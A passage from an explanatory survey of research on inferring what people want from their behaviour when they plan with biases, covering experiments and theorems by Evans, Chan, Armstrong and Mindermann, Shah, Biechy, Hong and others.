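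In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier walks, and the walker might have been mistaken about the restaurants. Thirty-one people explained the walk into the doughnut shop in their own words, and 40 explained the detour. The program and the judges had the same three leading kinds of explanation for each walk, but both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. Without background information, even people did not find temptation the obvious explanation. One judge, for example, wrote that the walker didn't know there was a closer doughnut shop.

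The third experiment is the weakest. Fifty people saw the three walks and judged which place the walker preferred, and 54% chose the café. The reported 95% interval is plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. If each person gave a single either-or answer, the interval should be about twice as wide. The result suggests that people don't just count visits, since a count would have favoured the doughnuts, but it is not good evidence that most of them inferred a preference for the café.

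Agreement with human judges is also an indirect test. If people tend to see temptation where there is none, a program that matches them will make the same mistake. Evans and his colleagues list a better standard of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

### When a bias helps the machine

A biased person's wishes can be easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, if the machine knows about the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people, which let them choose both the bias and the true reward function.

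They started from the Bellman update, a standard formula for planning. It sets the value of a state to the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. A program repeats the calculation until the values settle. Chan and his colleagues made each bias by changing one part of the formula:

| Part changed | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Picks better actions more often, but not always (Boltzmann) |
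| Probabilities of outcomes | Misjudges how random outcomes are, or is too optimistic or pessimistic about them |
| Size of rewards | Feels gains and losses differently |
| Adding up rewards over time | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Looks only a few steps ahead, undervalues the future, or discounts hyperbolically |

The first tests used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The machine observed up to 30 actions and was given the person's exact bias. For every type of bias except the one about gains and losses, at least one strength let the machine infer the reward better than it could from a rational person. A certain degree of optimism helped most. Many other strengths of bias, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

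This is because a rational person often makes the same choice under different preferences. Suppose one action is worth either 1 or 3 points to her and the other is worth nothing. If she is rational, she always takes the first action. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she takes it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 point and 95% of the time when it is worth 3, so a machine that knows β can tell the cases apart. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, another paper from 2021, similarly reports that when people decide without knowing all the facts, their preferences are easier to identify the more uncertain the decision is.

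The same thing happened on an icy grid of 25 squares with a hole and two rewards. A rational person always walked around the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 point or nothing. A person who looked only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward only when it was worth 1 point, so their choice revealed its value.

Chan and his colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two cars. The machine had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed:

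| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the machine gave the true weight |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

These percentages are converted from the paper's error scores. Guessing at random among the four weights would also give 25%, so the machine learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged in much the same way under all four. The short-sighted drivers drove worse, but they showed what they wanted by going off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed.

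Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who buys a gym membership but then goes home instead of exercising. They prove that in nearly any setting where an episode must end, a machine may be unable to infer the best policy for someone who discounts differently from her, even with unlimited data and an exact model of how she discounts. This is because several reward functions produce the same behaviour in her but call for different behaviour from a more patient person. A machine designed to help her act as she would without the bias may therefore be unable to determine what she would do.

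The two results are compatible. Chan and his colleagues asked how well a machine can pick from a short list of reward functions, while Skalse and Abate allowed every possible one. A designer who can rule out most reward functions in advance is closer to the first case.

### The harm from assuming random error

In another set of tests, Chan and his colleagues had the machine assume the Boltzmann model when the person had one of the other biases. The damage was much larger than the differences between the biases. In some cases the machine would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

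On the icy grid, for example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a more distant one. The Boltzmann model assumes she considered both, so the machine infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. It makes the same mistake about the walker at the door of the doughnut shop.

### Does the machine have to know the bias in advance?

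An obvious objection is that the machine isn't told what the person's bias is. Chan and colleagues partly answer this. In many of their tests, a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. It even helped to treat a person who looks a fixed number of steps ahead as one who discounts the future heavily, which is a different kind of short-sightedness. So a rough model can avoid much of the harm, but they acknowledge that getting the extra information out of a bias takes a precise model.

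A rough model can also be unsafe. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of human models, assuming the wrong discount rate can lead to inferring a reward function whose best policy is wrong.

Evans and his colleagues infer a person's bias together with their preferences, but they consider only the kinds of planner they specified in advance. Their program would classify a walker as naive even if he went into the doughnut shop because a friend waved from inside. Including more kinds of planner would help, but it would also allow more explanations of the same walk, and behaviour alone can't determine which is right without further assumptions.

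The bias could also be learned from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, errors included. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact program, and that loss was much larger than the gain. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

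More recent work on chess also uses human models learned from data. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses such a model to decide when to step in during a game, predicting how the player will continue afterwards instead of assuming perfect play. Chess makes this easier because the player's goal is known to be winning, so the machine can learn her errors without having to separate them from her wishes. With the walker, it has to infer both errors and wishes from the same steps.

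### When a simpler model is good enough

Planning with hyperbolic discounting takes a lot of computation, because the standard shortcuts rely on exponential discounting. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a machine that nudges people needs to model their discounting as hyperbolic. Their example is a health app that reminds a user why she is doing her physiotherapy, so that the distant goal counts for more.

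Moore and his colleagues propose that the app treat her as an exponential discounter whose factor per step is 1/(1 + k), the factor a hyperbolic discounter applies to the first step of waiting. She discounts later steps less, but the app applies the same factor to all of them, so it underestimates how much she cares about distant goals and is more likely to send a reminder. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such an app never misses a reminder she needs.

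For the walker, k = 1 gives a factor of one half. When he is three steps from the doughnut shop, the simple model gives the doughnut a value of 0.63 and the meal 0.16, so the app would remind him of the café while he is still heading there. It would also remind him at the shop door, when he needs it, so the drawback of the simpler model is the unnecessary earlier reminder.

Moore and his colleagues then simulated people with hyperbolic discounting in 1,000 random worlds. When the app had to learn how each world worked, the exponential model led to better results than the hyperbolic ones, even though it was the wrong model of these people. The hyperbolic model better predicted how people valued their options, but its few mistakes more often led the app to withhold a reminder someone needed. When the app didn't have to learn how the world worked, it did as well with the hyperbolic model as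 an app with perfect information.

The app still needs a value for k. Moore and his colleagues suggest estimating it with a questionnaire about money now or later, but k may change. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people repeatedly and found systematic changes in how they discounted. The choice of discount model can matter too. Akagi (2025), in *Delta Matters*, studied people who give less weight to everything that isn't immediate and also apply a steady discount over time. The best intervention depended critically on the steady discount, which many earlier studies had left out.

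Moore and his colleagues also left out preference reversal, the change of mind that leads the walker into the shop. Akagi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study it directly in *A Tractable Continuous-Time Model for Designing Interventions for Time-Inconsistent Agents*, where they look at how to set goals and rewards for people who plan to finish a task and later abandon it.

An app that nudges starts with the user's goal, and it can safely err by sending too many reminders. A machine that infers wishes has no similarly safe way to err. Moore and his colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen exponential model would also be good enough for inference. It would not be good enough for the walker. If each step multiplies value by γ, passing the nearer branch means the meal is worth more than 5/γ⁴, and going into the shop means it is worth less than 5/γ³. Since γ is at most 1, no value of the meal satisfies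 both conditions, and the machine would have to treat one of his two choices as noise.

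## A theorem that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants

The program that analysed the walker's route could separate his tastes from his weaknesses because it considered only a few kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine that knows nothing about how rational a person is cannot rule out any preferences from her behaviour alone.

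They make the machine's task as easy as possible. It knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict what she would do in any situation, including situations that will never arise. It also knows how the world responds to her actions. It has nothing left to learn from watching her, and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if the planner turns that reward function into that policy:

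p(R) = π

### Three readings of a cup of tea

Suppose a woman drinks tea every morning, although she also has coffee in the cupboard. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Reading | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| She dislikes tea and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
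| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the rewards are |

All three predict tea every future morning, but they call for different help. A machine should make her tea if she likes it and coffee if she dislikes tea. If she wants nothing, it doesn't matter what the machine does.

Observing more of her behaviour doesn't help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit any new fact. Suppose the machine also knows that she would switch to coffee if the price of tea doubled. If she likes tea, she would presumably rather keep the money. If she dislikes tea and chooses what she likes less, she must enjoy spending money so much that she would now prefer the expensive tea, so she chooses coffee. If she acts from habit, her habit includes drinking coffee when tea is expensive.

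The general proof is very short, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. For any policy, we can define a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it is given. This planner fits the policy when paired with any reward function, so one that rewards only umbrellas fits the tea drinker as well as one that rewards tea.

Bayes' rule shows what the machine lacks. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, it has to average over all the planners the person might have:

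P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is the probability assigned to each planner before the machine has seen any behaviour. The formula can't be evaluated without it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

This problem is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found. Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change the order of a person's preferences. Much of the rest disappears if the machine can observe a rational person in enough different environments. But when the person's rationality is unknown, the ambiguity is no longer harmless, and observing them in more environments doesn't remove it.

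### How much the machine could lose

The machine may not be able to make up for its ignorance by acting cautiously. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already proved that no cautious course of action works well under every possibility in a closely related problem, where a robot's reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot could treat that reward as false and bake cakes instead, but if any fault is possible, the reward for baking might be the false one, and the robot has no way to tell.

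Armstrong and Mindermann treat human error as a fault of the same kind. The machine sees a distorted version of the best policy and has to work out what the undistorted one would achieve. Its regret is the value it loses by not following the best policy for the person's true reward function. The result they take from Everitt and colleagues says that for any policy the machine follows:

largest regret over all reward functions ≥ ½ × largest regret that any policy could have

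Suppose the machine makes the woman's drink for ten mornings, and each drink is worth 1 point if it is the one she wants and 0 if it isn't. The worst possible regret is 10 points, for serving the wrong drink every time. If the machine serves tea on n mornings, its regret is 10 − n if she wants tea and n if she wants coffee. These two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues uses the same idea. Every reward function has an opposite, in which good and bad are swapped, and under some fault the robot cannot distinguish the two. Any reward it gains under one is therefore lost under the other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, either of which might be valuable. The most cautious policy alternates between them and loses half of the attainable value.

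The bound doesn't depend on how plausible each reward function is. If the machine is 99% sure that the woman wants tea, serving tea for ten mornings has an expected regret of only 0.1 points. The theorem allows such confidence, but the machine can't get it from her behaviour alone. The theorem also doesn't cover a machine that starts with a roughly correct human model, and the harm from small errors in such a model is a separate question.

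One NIPS (2018) reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's machine-learning conference submission saw little novelty in this part, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. The reviewer thought the argument about simplicity was the important contribution.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists also have multiple theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. It seems to work well for the tea drinker, since "she likes tea" sounds much simpler than "she dislikes tea and always picks the worst option".

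Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. In the standard way of turning this into probabilities, each additional bit of program halves the probability of an explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Anyone who has a program for the planner and the reward function can produce the policy by running one on the other.
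2. Some absurd pairs are hardly longer than the policy. The habit reading needs only a program for the policy and a reward of zero. Another pair gives 1 point for whatever the woman does in each situation and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. On this reading she never makes a mistake, and if she burns her tongue on the tea, she wanted to burn it. A further pair reverses both signs, so that everything she does is the worst thing she could have done.
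3. Any pair has an opposite of similar length. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner treat each reward as its negative, the behaviour stays the same.
4. The readings people would accept are much longer, because they contain a detailed account of which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is.

A machine that follows Occam's razor would then choose one of the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for programming languages that meet a certain condition. The fourth is a conjecture that they support with an informal argument.

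#### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could invent a language in which the sensible reading of the tea drinker is the single character "0" and every other reading takes millions of characters. Translating between any two languages changes lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as attaching a reward of zero or reversing two signs, add at most a few bits.

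The NIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version put no upper limit on this number. The objection matters because two pairs can be of "comparable complexity" and still have very different probabilities. If reversing the signs takes 20 extra bits, Occam's razor makes "likes tea" about a million times more probable than "dislikes tea", even if both programs are millions of bits long.

But nothing guarantees that the advantage goes to the right one. An instruction to take the lowest reward is about as short as an instruction to take the highest, and a list of rewards need not get longer when the signs are reversed. Whether the woman's supposed dislike of tea comes out a few bits shorter or longer might depend on the language used to describe it. The machine would be confident either way, because of the choice of language rather than anything about her.

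#### Are sensible readings really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the fourth step. The first is that human error is intricate. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs don't have to include any of this, because two of them treat her as making no errors and the pair with reversed signs treats every action as equally wrong.

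This shows that a sensible reading is complex, but her policy is complex too, since it includes how her spending responds to irrelevant numbers. We therefore need to compare the sensible reading with the shortest program for her policy. If people's brains contain something like a set of wishes and a flawed planner, the shortest program for the woman's behaviour might describe both. The habit reading would then have to contain that description and add a few bits of its own. The first two steps don't rule this out. But a brain may not divide so neatly, and the shortest program for its behaviour may not label one part as wishes and another as errors.

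Armstrong and Mindermann's second, stronger argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake even when they agree about what somebody did. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some of those people changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. If several sensible interpretations fit the same policy, choosing among them requires information that the policy does not contain.

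Their third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one. They call this indicative, not a proof. It is weak evidence, since physicists haven't finished their search for simple laws either. But physicists can test a proposed law against new observations, whereas here every pair predicts the same behaviour.

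Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the habit reading, because a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard absurd pairs, but it would allow a mixture in which the woman acts from habit in half of all situations and wants to do exactly what she does in the other half.

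The conjecture in the fourth step therefore remains open. But the opposite pairs in the third step don't depend on it, and they are enough to show that favouring short programs is an unsafe way to decide whether somebody likes tea.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it cannot learn from observing behaviour. One example is that people usually choose what they like, and the Boltzmann model is a much more specific one. They hope that researchers can find a minimal set of these assumptions and let the machine learn the rest from data.

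Looking inside the person may not avoid the problem. An appendix to the paper describes Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens, and he can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. Two exactly opposite reward functions could explain her call. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

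If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. We could tell what she wants from the code, but only if we knew that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. A brain has no labelled variables, so somebody has to decide what its signals represent.

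#### People already agree about each other

We infer one another's wishes all the time, even though the theorem applies to us too. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. In a later post, *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong notes that if somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, nearly everyone will conclude that he is angry with you. Nearly everyone will also agree that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong attributes this agreement to evolution, which gave people similar mental machinery for judging one another and themselves.

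*Humans interpreting humans* turns this agreement into an assumption that a machine could use, namely that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about them. This is enough to settle the tea drinker's case, because hardly anybody would believe that she hates tea and chooses it for that reason.

It helps less with the errors that matter most for alignment. Fifty people who saw the walker's three routes to lunch split almost evenly over which place he preferred. Armstrong also notes that such judgements vary between cultures and even within the same person. Even when people agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

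Researchers often make this assumption without stating it. They adjust a model until the simulated person looks human, and Armstrong sees nothing wrong with that as long as they admit they are building in their own view of rationality. Adjusting the settings of an image recogniser is different because its results can be checked against correct answers.

#### Errors as a sensible use of limited thought

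Resource-rational theories restrict planners in a more principled way. They treat a person as making the best use of limited computation, either by weighing the reward from a better decision against the time and effort of thinking harder, or by picking the best of the few calculations she can manage. Many apparent biases could then be good shortcuts for the situations in which they developed. For example, a habit of drinking tea saves the woman from comparing drinks every morning.

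This would rule out the interpretation that she dislikes tea and picks the worst option, because finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best one and gains her nothing. It would also make her habit evidence of what she likes, since a habit is worth having only if it usually leads to something she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such theories could in principle show which planners are likely, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced requires assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Even without the appeal to ancestors, the claim that people do as well as they can with limited thought is a normative assumption. It may be a good one, but nobody could derive it from the tea drinker's behaviour.

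### An attempt to learn the errors from data

A wrong normative assumption can do harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work. But if a machine assumes that her only bias is towards immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

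In 2019 they tested whether a machine could learn how people plan with fewer assumptions. They kept one in every version of the experiment, that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to escape the theorem, because a person who always picks the worst option is consistent too. So they added one of two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** The machine knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It learns her planner from these and uses it to infer her rewards in the others.
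- **Near-optimal behaviour.** The machine starts with a planner that imitates perfect choices, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit what she did.

The tests used 12 kinds of simulated person on grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some people planned perfectly, some gave in to temptation, some looked only a short way ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The machine had 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with known rewards, it knew the rewards in 7,000 of them and had to infer the other 1,000. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the most it could have earned:

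| What the machine did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann errors | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from perfect choices | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem by showing that a machine can become better at predicting people while learning almost nothing useful about what they want. This machine made no assumption about how rational the person was, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. But on new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the actions of a person who planned perfectly, while the machine that started from perfect choices predicted only 63.6%.

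All five machines in the table relied on a neural network's imprecise planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner and simulated a person who chose perfectly, the score rose to 98.1%. The versions that learned scored between 86% and 89%.

An exact planner does better than a learned one only if its assumptions about the person are close to the truth. The exact planner beat both learned planners for all six simulated people who made no random errors. However, it scored 8.7% for a person who planned well but made Boltzmann errors, and its average over all 12 people was 71.9%, well below both learned planners.

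The added assumptions also need support from outside the data. Researchers can learn what a person wanted in 7,000 tasks only by asking her, assigning her a goal or guessing. Assuming near-optimal behaviour is reasonable for tasks that people do well, but least reliable where their biases are severe. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since people may have different habits for different kinds of problem. Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can make preferences easier to infer, but a machine first has to identify the bias.

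### Testing people as well as watching them

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a machine can tell a biased person from an unbiased one if it can interfere with what happens to them as well as watch them.

In the model, a person repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with fixed probabilities she doesn't know. Suppose the tea drinker has four teas, and each morning's cup is either good or bad. She updates her beliefs about each tea using Bayes' rule. To choose, she draws a random guess about each tea's quality from her current beliefs and takes the tea with the highest guess, so she sometimes tries one she is unsure about. She reasons correctly but may misjudge whether a cup was good. The machine observes which tea she picks but not whether the cup was good.

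#### A bias that watching cannot reveal

Suppose first that her misjudgements have nothing to do with her expectations. She recognises a good cup 75% of the time and mistakes a bad cup for a good one 15% of the time. If a tea is good on 60% of mornings, she experiences a good cup on 51% of them:

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51

She therefore chooses exactly as an accurate taster would if the tea were good on 51% of mornings. A machine without information about the quality of the teas can't tell the two people apart, however long it observes them. Biechy and colleagues prove this in general for biases of this fixed kind. In their simulations, several statistical methods and a small language model did no better than guessing.

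#### A bias that a test can reveal

A person with confirmation bias recognises every success, but the more she believes in an option, the more likely she is to explain away its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that she may choose an inferior option forever. In one simulation, she had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased person after 1,000 rounds.

The machine can test for this bias by making her favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person notices and switches, while a person with a strong confirmation bias carries on because she mistakes the bad cups for good ones. In the main simulation, the machine could identify the type of person with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds if it forced her to keep choosing the same option, and after 27 rounds if it let her choose freely. The guaranteed upper limit for the forced version was 260 rounds. Free choice was easier on unbiased people, who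 had about 10 failures on average instead of 16.

The test works only if the person is already confident in the option and the bias is strong enough. It can also fail to detect a fixed bias. If the tea drinker sometimes fails to recognise a good cup but never mistakes a bad one for a good one, she perceives every forced failure correctly and still looks exactly like an accurate taster with slightly worse tea.

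Biechy and colleagues prove that watching fails to detect a fixed bias and that testing works for confirmation bias. They say it is an open question whether a machine could detect confirmation bias just by watching, so they have not shown that the test reveals a bias that watching could not.

No people took part in the experiments. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real users, who would become frustrated or leave. They say developers should never fabricate outcomes, and they suggest limiting such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented.

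#### How far this answers the theorem

Tests are valuable in practice because a real machine has observed only a small part of anyone's policy, and a test produces behaviour it would not otherwise have seen. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine, however, is given the whole policy, including what the person would do if somebody tested or manipulated her. A test adds no information, so the theorem still holds.

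Biechy and colleagues can infer more from behaviour because they make more normative assumptions. Their machine compares an unbiased person with one whose bias has a known form, and they assume that both want successes and learn by Bayes' rule. If the tea drinker orders the same tea after 16 bitter cups, the machine will infer that she is explaining the bitterness away, because these assumptions rule out the possibility that she likes her tea bitter.

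## How much a wrong model of the person matters

A designer can add hyperbolic discounting or confirmation bias to a human model, but people will still do things the model doesn't predict. Hong and colleagues therefore asked whether a nearly correct model is good enough. A small error in the human model might cause a large error in the inferred reward function, in which case inferring what people want from their behaviour may never be safe. Or the inferred rewards might get more accurate whenever the model does, so that better psychology would lead directly to better-aligned machines. Their theorems show that either can happen, depending on how the person's behaviour varies with her rewards.

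### Measuring the two errors

A reward function usually has adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as the weights a traveller puts on price and stops. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. If reaching a goal is worth 3 points to a person and the machine infers 2.5, the squared error is 0.25. They chose not to measure how well a machine would perform with the inferred rewards, because that depends on the environment, and in some environments even a tiny error in the rewards does great damage.

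For the human model, they use a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = average of log(true probability of an action / probability the model gave it)

The average is over the actions the person really takes. If she picks tea over coffee on 70% of mornings and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is about 0.02. The divergence is zero for a perfect model and infinite for one that gives zero probability to something she sometimes does.

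The paper's negative result measures the model's error by its largest divergence from the person's behaviour, in any situation and under any reward function she might have. The positive result uses the average divergence over the situations she actually meets, given her true rewards. Both choices make the theorems stronger, because even a model that is almost right everywhere can lead the machine to infer the wrong rewards, while the guarantee requires accuracy only in the situations the person encounters.

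### A tiny error that ruins the inference

The negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a dimmer switch. For any assumed human model and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as we like, but whose true rewards are far from the ones the machine infers. The construction works as follows:

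1. Let the machine infer reward parameters from the observed actions.
2. Choose very different parameters and call these the true ones.
3. Draw a tiny interval around each observed action. Make a person with the true parameters extremely fond of the actions inside these intervals, and let her follow the model everywhere else.
4. Shrink the intervals until the divergence is as small as required.

According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest possible. This is slightly too strong. If the machine infers a value in the middle of a range, the true value is at most half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the largest possible, though a quarter is still a very large error.

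In the paper's example, actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and a single parameter sets whether the person likes low or high ones. Suppose the action is the brightness of a lamp. The machine sees the person set the lamp to full brightness once and infers that she likes bright rooms. In fact she likes the dark, but she is a billion times more likely to choose a setting in a tiny range around full brightness than the machine's model predicts. The range is so narrow that she still hardly ever chooses a setting in it, so the model is almost perfect, but the machine's only observation comes from that range.

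Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they are right. The proof constructs a person to fit data that have already been collected. A real person's quirks exist before the machine starts observing her, and if they affect so few of her actions, the machine will rarely see them. The construction also fails for a lamp that can only be on or off, because a huge attraction to "on" would then make the divergence large.

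### A guarantee for well-behaved models

The positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Take any one action and plot the logarithm of its probability against a reward parameter. The condition says that this curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c, so it can have only one peak. If both the person's real behaviour and the machine's model meet the condition, then:

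expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the bound on the squared error is 0.08. Halving the divergence halves this bound to 0.04, but lowers the bound on the error itself only from about 0.28 to 0.20. Halving the bound on the error would take a model with a quarter of the divergence.

When the machine has plenty of data, we can derive the bound in three steps:

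1. At the true parameters, the machine's model predicts the person's behaviour less well than the true probabilities would. The shortfall is exactly the average divergence.
2. The machine chooses other parameters only if they fit the data better. No parameters can fit better than the true probabilities, so the improvement is at most the average divergence.
3. Strong log-concavity means that the fit worsens by at least (c/2) × d² at a distance d from the best-fitting parameters. The true parameters are only slightly worse than the best-fitting ones, so they can't be far away.

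For this argument, the condition has to hold only for the machine's model, which helps because a designer can inspect that model but not the person. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model would recover the true rewards from the data, so the bound excludes errors caused by ambiguous behaviour.

#### How large is c?

The size of c matters a great deal. Suppose the unknown parameter is how many points more chocolate ice cream is worth to someone than vanilla, and she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The curve then bends by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks chocolate. The value of c is the smallest bend anywhere in the range the machine considers:

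| Largest difference the machine considers | Probability of chocolate at that difference | c | Bound on squared error when divergence is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 points | 95% | 0.045 | 0.89 |
| 5 points | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 6.0 |

Someone who nearly always picks chocolate reveals little about how strongly she prefers it, and the same is true of the perfectly rational people in Chan and colleagues' simulations. A slightly wrong model of such a person can therefore change the estimate of her preference a lot.

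#### When the condition fails

Hong and colleagues use the same two flavours to explain why the condition is reasonable. If someone prefers chocolate, making chocolate more rewarding will never make her switch to vanilla. More generally, once increasing a parameter has made an action less attractive, increasing the parameter further must not make the action attractive again.

Hong and colleagues also give a simple case that breaks this condition. A person stands in the middle of a grid of nine squares and can go up. Going up is best for her if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. When the machine sees her go up, the parameter could be low or high, so the curve has two peaks. A tiny change to the model could move the best estimate from one peak to the other. They warn that a designer who relies on the bound without checking the condition could get a disastrously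 wrong reward function and never know.

### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

The experiments tested whether ordinary human biases cause the kind of trouble shown in the negative result. On three grids of 32 squares, a simulated person could head past squares of lava to a distant goal worth 3 points, or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a direction she hadn't chosen. The machine was given all her rewards except the value of the goal, which it had to infer on a scale from 1 to 4, assuming that she made Boltzmann errors.

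Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal even when the stopping place was better. Others were short-sighted and preferred the stopping place. In both cases the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but more slowly, and small divergences led to small errors. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. On one grid, the same misjudgement about slipping changed the person's behaviour more than on the others, and the reward error rose faster too.

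For such biases, Hong and colleagues also prove upper limits on the divergence. For short-sightedness, the limit is:

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / ((1 − machine's factor) × (1 − person's factor))

These grids had five actions, and the machine's discount factor was 0.98. If the person's was 0.97, the upper limit on the divergence is 500, about 25,000 times the divergence in the tea example. The limit shrinks in proportion to the bias, but it is far too loose to be reassuring, so the case for optimism here depends on the experiments.

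The other test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position, a number from 0 to 1, from 10,000 observations of a simulated player's moves. Some players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others were still learning the game. The reward error again rose with the divergence, but more slowly.

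Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their pooled games and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the machine a series of models that mixed this program with a near-perfect player. The more of the human program the model contained, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

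This is encouraging, but real research on human behaviour won't improve a model by mixing in more and more of the right answer. The ten players were also colleagues of the researchers, and pooling their games hid the differences between them. The most important limitation is that the machine had to infer only one unknown number in every test, which left few ways for a wrong model to mislead it.

### Rewards that a slightly wrong model can't rule out

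A wrong model of the person is a much bigger problem if the machine has to consider every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in a human model are harmless when the machine has unlimited data. The answer depends on how accurate the inferred reward function has to be.

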